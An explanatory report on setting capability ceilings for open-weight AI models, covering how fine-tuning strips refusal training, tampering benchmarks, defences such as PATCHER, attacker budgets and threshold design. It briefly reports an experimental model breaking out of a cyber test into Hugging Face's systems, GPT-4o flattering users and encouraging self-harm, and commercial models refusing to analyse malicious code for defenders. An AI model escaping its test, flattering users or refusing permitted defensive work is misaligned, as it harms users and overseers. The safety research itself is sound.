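# Capability limits for open-weight AI models, measured after fine-tuning and tampering

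## Open weights, removable safeguards and two ways to write a rule

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A capability limit for such a model is a rule, or a developer's own commitment, on how capable the model may be in a hazardous field, chiefly biology or cybersecurity. These limits are harder to write for open-weight models than for models that stay on their developers' servers, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, and the retrained copy may do things the original declined to do. Whoever writes the limit has to decide whether it covers only the model as released or also versions that hostile users have changed.

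### What a downloader gets

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what should follow. Weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts until the predictions are good. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website in October 2026, it described the model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

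"Open source" is common but imprecise shorthand for these models, because their developers usually keep the training data and code private, as Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

With a hosted model, requests and answers pass through the developer's servers. The developer can screen both with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse, ban customers, patch the model or withdraw it. A downloader runs the model out of the developer's sight. Some developers release filters alongside their weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these as trivial for a downloader to disable. The downloader can also tamper with the model itself, which means making any change to its weights or internal signals. Researchers have studied further training most, but tampering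 also includes cutting out parts of the network and merging it with another model.

Most people who modify open-weight models have ordinary reasons for it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a base that no provider can alter or discontinue. Sometimes the lack of controls is also useful. Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in summer 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

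Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The barrier is lower than this suggests because, as they also note, one person who has made a harmful version can pass it on to many others, who then only need to run it. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

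Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already hold. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only if users choose to switch. Since a developer can release a closed model later but can't undo a release, it has to judge the model's dangers before releasing it.

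### How a model learns a fact, and how it learns to decline

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns language and broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

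Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. Training after pretraining can add ability as well as change how a model responds. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more of this later training, and its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks was 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. A hostile user can therefore tamper with a model by fine-tuning it, either to remove a safeguard or to teach it something new.

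Developers use this later stage for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Lock-picking can serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Imagine a model that was pretrained on many locksmiths' manuals and then trained to decline questions about opening other people's locks. It declines when asked how to pick a common door lock, but the explanation is still in its weights, and a user who can undo the refusal training can get it. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often do this easily.

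Pretraining data filtering removes text on the hazardous subject before pretraining, so that the model does not learn it. A model that never read the locksmiths' manuals, or anything like them, may answer the same question with a guess or nonsense because it has not learned the answer. A hostile user would have to teach it the subject, which requires suitable text and more training. However, the user can get around this protection by pasting a manual into the conversation. Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which a model ignorant of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer.

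The two safeguards can look the same from the outside, because neither model explains how to pick the lock, but they differ in what remains in the model for a tamperer to find.

### Hazardous fields and the distance to the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues consider four severe risks: offensive hacking, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. They exclude loss of control from the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence for including it. Public tests of tampered models have dealt chiefly with biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues find filtering training data most promising when the text to be removed belongs to a whole scientific or engineering domain, and they cite work in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. They consider it an open question whether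 filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use so many of the same skills.

How much a limit matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. Its figure for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months.

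The estimate rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a compiled program does. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring ten or more years' experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

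DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison, fits the headline less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer ranges. At list prices, a full-length run on a range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

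AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The figure of four to seven months therefore applies to the models roughly as their developers released them, and a determined attacker may use them differently. The tests cover only cybersecurity, so they provide no evidence about biology.

Later measurements give a similar picture:

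| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average |

GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. The figure for it comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data insight from the research organisation Epoch AI. The general figure is Epoch AI's average on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete working cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the same ability in one of its own closed models five months earlier.

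In December 2026 AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new, better-defended ranges.

A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week before its Kimi result, reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off could break into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. If the lag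 persists, people will be able to download a model with that level of skill around the middle of 2027, and no developer will be able to switch the safeguards back on.

### Prescriptive rules and outcome standards

A rule-maker can try to limit such capabilities in two ways. A prescriptive rule requires developers to take a specific measure, such as filtering text on dangerous pathogens out of their pretraining data. An outcome standard limits what the model can do and lets developers choose how to comply. Similarly, a government can regulate car exhaust by requiring every car to have a catalytic converter or by limiting what comes out of the tailpipe.

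A prescriptive rule sets out in advance what the developer must do, but a developer can take the required measure and still release a very capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to an example. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights and says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI then found it as good at attacking networks as the closed frontier model of five months before. The cut may well have had an effect, since AISI's result doesn't show how the model would have scored without it. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so a cut confined to the later data would have left in place whatever K3 had already learned. A rule requiring only the removal of hacking data might have allowed this release, while a capability limit set below the June frontier would have stopped it.

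An outcome standard needs a capability ceiling, the highest level of a hazardous capability that it allows. Tse and colleagues come close to this with "red lines", which are outcomes they consider unacceptable, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. They want developers of open-weight models to act at lower levels of measured capability than developers of hosted models, because filters and access controls can reduce some of the risk from hosted models. They note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

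Either kind of rule binds only developers within its jurisdiction, and Hedlin (2026) stresses in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin expects open-weight models to need their own safety regime, because users can change the weights and developers cannot recall them.

An outcome standard is difficult to apply here because its effect depends on which version of the model must meet it. Similarly, a tailpipe limit is stricter if the car must still meet it after the owner removes the catalytic converter than if the car only has to meet it on leaving the factory. For a hosted model the difference is usually small, because the developer controls the version that people use. (Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have bypassed safeguards that way too.) But users can make as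 many versions of an open-weight model as they like.

The ceiling might be a maximum score on a test of hazardous biology. If it applies to the model as released, refusal training may be enough to comply, because a model that declines every question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. If it applies after tampering, refusal training helps little, and the developer has to filter the training data, find another safeguard that survives retraining, or keep the weights private. But the ceiling cannot sensibly apply after every possible change. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and an attacker with unlimited means could train a dangerous model from scratch. A standard for the modified model must therefore specify an attacker budget, meaning the amount of compute, data, skill and tools the attacker is assumed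 to have.

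## Why a test of the released model alone can mislead

A test of the released model may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. This matters a great deal for an open-weight model if refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and users can recover it cheaply. Researchers have studied both conditions.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether fine-tuning changes what a model can do or only which of its abilities it uses. This is hard to tell with a commercial model because outsiders don't know exactly what it learned in pretraining, so they built small models with abilities they had chosen.

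Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count letters in a string, with plenty of practice on *a* and very little on *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model learned to give the right answer, but only on strings with that pattern. Apparently, it still counted the *a*s and had learned to add one. If f(x) is the pretrained ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small addition they call a "wrapper". Deleting a handful of the model's neurons removed the wrapper, and the model counted *a*s again.

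Refusal training may work the same way. In the lock-picking example, f would be everything the model has learned about locks, and g would turn an answer about someone else's lock into a refusal. A user who removes g does not have to teach the model anything about locks, which would explain why a little further training is enough.

The closest experiment to refusal training used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Several versions of the fine-tuning worked poorly, but two brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%. A comparison model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also scored 12%. The researchers then trained all three to write twists:

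| Steps of further training | Two models fine-tuned to avoid twists | Model that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The three models would have scored the same on a test at step 0. The two with hidden knowledge then moved ahead, but the comparison model had caught up by step 3,000, so lacking the knowledge slowed relearning without preventing it. The percentages mostly change in increments of one-sixteenth, which suggests small samples, so gaps of about ten points probably mean little. The models' prediction errors are firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, these errors fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison model never reached.

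The letter-counting and children's-story experiments are far removed from chatbots, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real chat models. Fine-tuning these models on 100 examples with no harmful content raised the share of harmful requests they answered from near 0% to as much as 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

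Guo and colleagues then examined how fine-tuning had affected refusals inside one of the models. At each layer, they compared the model's highest score for a word that would begin a refusal with its highest score for a word that would begin an answer. The model refuses if the refusal score is higher at the last layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the answer score rose earlier and went higher. A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals, which fits the idea that the model could still recognise a harmful request.

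*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) links such findings to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that this kind of training mainly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core abilities alone. The wrapper account leaves open whether some form of fine-tuning could delete knowledge. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning "rarely" alters underlying abilities, but in their counting models, larger changes to the weights damaged the original skill more than small ones did. They called for methods other than fine-tuning to delete unsafe abilities.

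### What happens to refusals under tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a standard set of tampering tests because developers of defences had each been using their own. The team tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Most were deliberate attempts to remove refusals, and the rest imitated an ordinary user adapting the model to harmless work. An automated grader then rated the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

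Clumsy tampering can badly damage a model's general abilities, so Hossain and colleagues counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped this condition, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. It may have answered harmful requests readily, but its answers were probably of little use.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. None of the 21 had more than 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has several hundred times as many. But larger models were not protected by their size in a smaller trial, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

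Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had already trained to resist tampering. One of them lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before anyone tampered with it, it scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences and concluded that these "largely fail". The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one of them cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences might stop a careless or poorly equipped attacker, so how they are judged depends on the attacker budget.

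The measured strength of a defence also depends on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that developers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, whereas outside testers put the best at several hundred.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported that two types of defended model generally gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time, but simple, well-known methods raised the rate to between 16% and 96%. Their explanation, which is close to the wrapper account, is that the defences strengthen refusals but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. Their own remedy lowered the rates by 10–20%.

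Harmless fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety training, though less than hostile fine-tuning does. For the unprotected 8-billion-weight Llama model, Hossain and colleagues report an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the hostile kinds. More safety training beforehand seems to help. In *LoX* (2025), a model trained on 22,500 safety examples gave harmful answers 33% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, compared with 15% for a model trained on 65,600. Users may not notice the loss of safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often fail to flag it.

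### A stronger defence

One reply from researchers who build defences is that earlier ones had trained against attacks that were too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by a group mostly from Tsinghua University, presents a method called PATCHER that simulates longer ones. ("Scaling" refers to the length of the simulated attack. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.)

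PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. In the attack stage it retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how far the weights have moved. Call the original weights θ and the movement δ. In the defence stage it trains the original to make this quantity small:

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L measures how poorly the model does at giving safe responses, and α, which the researchers set at one half, controls the balance between the two terms. The model is therefore trained to respond safely both as it is and as it would be after the attack. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses the same δ for many rounds of defence before computing a new one.

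The researchers then fine-tuned the defended models on fresh harmful examples. When these resembled those used in PATCHER's training, the models gave harmful answers 18–27% of the time on three tests, compared with 39–59% after ordinary safety training. The benefit was smaller with unfamiliar examples, where the worst result was 71%, compared with 76% after ordinary training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The defended models remained useful for harmless fine-tuning, and the defence took 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

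PATCHER is a real advance on the earlier defences, at least in its developers' own tests. But it is less useful for limiting capability than a reader might infer from the percentages. It is not designed to remove knowledge, and an attacker whose model refuses four requests out of five can usually rephrase and ask again.

### The argument for testing the modified model

These results support an argument that a capability limit should apply to the model after tampering:

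1. Some people who download a model will modify it, and nobody can prevent this or take their copies back. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.
2. Refusal training mostly leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights.
3. Users can remove refusals cheaply, and no published defence reliably stops them without badly damaging the model.
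4. So if a model gets a low score because it refuses, the score is a poor guide to what its users will be able to do with it.
5. The purpose of a capability limit is to restrict what people can do with the model.
6. The limit should therefore apply to the modified model, up to a stated attacker budget.

The best-supported finding is that refusals are easy to remove. Several groups have found this independently, in many models and with many kinds of tampering.

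The evidence that hazardous knowledge survives is weaker. Jain and colleagues worked with toy models, and Guo and colleagues tested ordinary science questions. Hossain and colleagues used a grader that rewards specific and convincing answers, which can still be wrong. They also left out models designed to lack knowledge of a subject. A tampered model could comply with a request for help with a biological weapon but know too little to be useful. A tester would have to get past the refusals to find that out, so this uncertainty is a reason to test the modified model.

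A regulator could choose a different purpose for the limit. If it only wanted to stop casual misuse by people who run the model unmodified, a limit on the released version might be enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* addresses more serious misuse, and describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Would capable attackers need the model?

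Fine-tuning a large model takes skill and hardware, and perhaps anyone with both could do without the model's help. Concordia AI and Z.ai come close to this view in their framework, where they attribute the risk of misuse mainly to well-resourced actors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is sceptical for a different reason, cautioning that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use.

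However, a person may well know how to train a model without knowing how to grow a pathogen, or the reverse. Some attackers also won't need to fine-tune a model themselves, since other people can share altered copies. CSIS itself expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools instead of building their own. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

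The objection is valid against a very low ceiling. If a tampered model adds little to what existing models and sources already provide, its marginal risk is small and there is not much reason to forbid it.

### Should the person who modifies the model answer for it?

Someone who strips a model's safeguards and does harm with it seems more to blame than the developer who added them. On this view, a rule should judge the model as released and leave the rest to the law on misuse. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, leans this way. It treats guardrails as the fairest basis for judging a model, since developers can test and improve them between releases. It also asks whether anyone should release a model with dangerous latent abilities and weak guardrails.

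Assigning blame afterwards does little to prevent the harm. A court must first identify who is accountable, which Casper and colleagues point out is hard because open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries. Licence terms are also difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Some people also weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it, and it would be odd to hold a hospital liable for doing so when it fine-tunes a model on its own records.

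The developer is the last party able to act on every copy of a model at once. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that this control ends when the weights are public. Still, a developer can't reasonably answer for everything that others might build from a model, and a standard can limit the attacker resources it covers, excluding an attacker with a large stock of hazardous data and computing power.

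### Is it a ban under another name?

If every capable model fails a capability test after someone tampers with it, a rule requiring tampered models to pass forbids the open release of such models in practice. The dispute over this became public in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

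Two days later, Masnick (2026) replied on the news site Techdirt, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells closed models and has released no open ones. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks the more practical question of whether any government could carry out a ban.

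A model could lose its refusals to tampering and still stay below a capability ceiling. After tampering, all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested began answering harmful requests, but one of them has only 0.6 billion weights and presumably contains very little knowledge that would help an attacker. It could therefore stay below a ceiling on hazardous biology. A large model might too, if its developer had kept the subject out of the pretraining data.

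The objection is much stronger for cybersecurity, because attack and defence overlap heavily and developers want their models to be good at coding. A low ceiling on cyber capability might well rule out open release of every leading model, and people who favour such a ceiling should admit this. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as a middle course. A developer could fully open a model only after demonstrating its safety, and would restrict access if misuse were a credible threat.

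### What would the rule forfeit?

Open models have benefits that a capability limit could reduce. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. The same article says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates more American open models. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

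Hedlin's main concern is that if the United States prohibited open-weight models, Chinese ones would keep spreading to other countries and the risks would get worse.

Most of these benefits do not require hazardous knowledge. A business that wants to keep its data on its own machines does not need a model with knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a ceiling confined to biology might sacrifice very little. Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese open-weight model after the attack on its systems suggests that a ceiling on cybersecurity capabilities would remove real benefits. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. A ceiling on open models would lengthen that time, but defenders without such access would wait longer for comparable tools.

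Hedlin's worry about China applies to any rule that only one country adopts, whichever version of the model it covers. He proposes that the United States build frontier open-weight models with safeguards that users can't easily remove, which he thinks would also make it easier to agree on mutual standards with China. He suggests that the government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. Those criteria could include a limit on what the model can do after tampering, which would give developers a financial reason to meet it.

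## How a ceiling after tampering is defined and measured

Whether a government rewards developers for staying under such a limit or forbids them to exceed it, testers need a definition they can apply. A compact one is:

*The highest score that any modification within budget B can reach must stay at or below threshold T.*

In symbols, let M be the released model, a(M) the model after a modification a, and S(a(M)) the modified model's score on a chosen test. The standard is then

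H(B) = max S(a(M)) ≤ T

where the maximum is over every modification that an attacker with budget B could make. As the budget grows, H(B) can rise or stay the same but never fall, since a richer attacker can do everything a poorer one can.

Researchers already use similar concepts. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to find the most damage that any attack in a varied collection could do. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to track the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning the capability a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning.

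### Choices that change the verdict

Before anyone can apply the formula, the rule-maker has to decide how broadly to define the hazardous field. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that researchers often use to test safeguards, covers six biology topics. These include bioweapons and bioterrorism, which few people need to know about, and viral vectors, which medical researchers use in gene therapy. A low ceiling on the whole test would therefore hinder some legitimate users more than a ceiling on the bioweapons questions alone.

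Whether a model is under a ceiling also depends on which tools it may use during the test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 AI-generated biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Models pretrained on filtered data still did well when given the relevant summary with the question. Such a model could exceed a ceiling only when tested with tools.

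A test without tools probably understates what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, since the attacker can connect it to the internet. One argument for leaving tools out is that the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could simply read it. But finding the right paper is itself a skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

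The formula takes the worst result, but testers still have to decide which results are eligible. When Hossain and colleagues lowered the share of general ability that tampered models had to keep from 90% to 80%, harmfulness scores rose, with especially large jumps for two small models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The number of attempts per question also affects the result, because a model that fails once may succeed on its tenth try.

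The test questions must also stay out of the attacker's training data. Otherwise "any modification" would include training the model on the answers, and every model could score 100%. For this reason, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), omitted the tampered model's scores on two sets of hacking challenges used in its training.

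### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A tester can't try every modification, so they report the best score among those they try. That score is a lower bound on H(B), the quantity that the standard limits, and H(B) may well be higher.

Suppose the threshold is 60. If one modification within the budget raises the model's score to 64, and the difference is larger than the test's random error, the model has failed regardless of any further test results. If the best of 20 modifications reaches 55, the true maximum might be 55, or an untried attack might reach 80.

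Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show how large the gap can be. They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. Then they applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are forms of further training meant to suppress what a model knows about a subject. They tested the results with no attack, with five attacks that changed only the text given to the model, and with six kinds of tampering:

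| Test | WMDP-Bio scores of the eight unlearned models |
|---|---|
| No attack | 24–32% |
| Strongest text-only attack | 27–39% |
| Strongest tampering attack | 36–71% |

Random guessing scores 25%. With a ceiling of 40%, all eight models would have passed both with no attack and under text-only attacks. Seven would have failed after tampering, with scores of 57% or more. One of those seven rose from 24% to 71%, which is about what the original model scored.

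The eighth, at 36%, used a method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which its developers had reported was the first to withstand their own hostile testing. It held up best here, but the model could barely write fluent text, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama. O'Brien and colleagues later chose not to use the method as a comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run, and partly because two outside groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. The developers' testing was accurate for the attacks it covered but provided little evidence about attacks other people would think of.

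Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract. This wording is loose, since a simulation can only raise the lower bound. It is defensible only as a claim about prompting, because Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually brought out more suppressed knowledge than text-only attacks did. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might achieve, but not of what better fine-tuning might achieve.

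A pass is still useful evidence, and it is stronger if the testers were skilled, independent of the developer and well funded. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough for several times the expected load. A tester could similarly use a larger budget than the standard assumes. A regulator can also set the pass mark below the ceiling. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates. If the real concern begins at 60, a regulator might require the best score found to be no higher than 50. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, because the tester doesn't know how much the search has missed.

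### How to state an attacker's budget

Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the measures in use, and regard the lack of a common one as an unsolved problem. (A step is one round of updates to the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.) Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What makes it attractive | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Easy to count | A step can cover a little text or a lot |
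| Tokens | Shows how much text the attacker used | Ignores how relevant or accurate the text was |
| Compute | Allows comparison between methods | Often covers only the successful run |
| Money | Relates directly to real attackers | Buys more as hardware gets cheaper |
| Cost of data | May be what actually stops an attacker | Falls to almost nothing if someone shares the data |
| Skill | Separates amateurs from professionals | Hard to measure, and experts can share their results |

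Of these, step counts are probably the most likely to mislead readers outside the field, because they sound like a measure of difficulty. In their heaviest fine-tuning test, O'Brien and colleagues trained models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text. That was far more than earlier studies had used and demanding by the field's standards, but it took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Casper and colleagues likewise note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

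Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, strong technical skills and the ability to collect specialised data. At the same rental price, one million dollars would buy about 10,000 times as much computing as O'Brien and colleagues used. Part of that difference is due to model size, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Even so, "resists 10,000 steps" and "stays under the ceiling against a million-dollar attacker" are claims about attackers with very different resources.

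Compute and money are easier to interpret, but a tester has to decide whether failed attempts count. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each attack on each model to find the settings that worked best. An attacker might have to pay for all 40 runs, but would need only one if they already knew those settings. A tester who sets a budget in dollars is therefore also assuming some level of skill, even if the rule doesn't state it.

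Data is the part of the budget that researchers understand least. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which suggests that data could hold back a novice with plenty of computing power. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a bottleneck data is. If one person assembles the data and publishes it or the finished model, others don't have to repeat the work.

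Tse and colleagues approach the question through types of attacker:

- ordinary users, who run models without changing the weights and rely on published tricks
- skilled developers, who have one machine and publicly available fine-tuning tools
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, who have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's

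These descriptions are more informative than a number of steps, but they can't be treated as separate budgets, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered. Anyone setting a standard that assumes tampering only by a skilled developer would therefore need some reason to think that nobody more capable will publish a modified copy.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could do a great deal of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This seems the right upper limit for measuring a ceiling, because beyond it the release itself makes little difference. Tse and colleagues assume the most capable attacker when they ask what a well-resourced actor could extract, which goes too far if taken literally. An attacker with a developer's resources might be able to train a dangerous model without the released weights, so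 a test with that budget would largely measure what the attacker could do alone.

A usable attacker budget has to specify compute, data, skill and whether the attacker may use outside tools, rather than give a single number. It also has to be revised as prices fall.

### Absolute and marginal thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed score, while a marginal threshold limits how much a new release may add to what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It also describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

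An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100 and all scores come from models that testers have tampered with, using the same budget each time. The absolute rule sets a ceiling of 60. The marginal rule allows a new model to score at most 5 points more than the best open-weight model already available, which at the start scores 50. Four developers then release models one after another:

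| Model | Score after tampering | Gain over the best earlier model | Absolute rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
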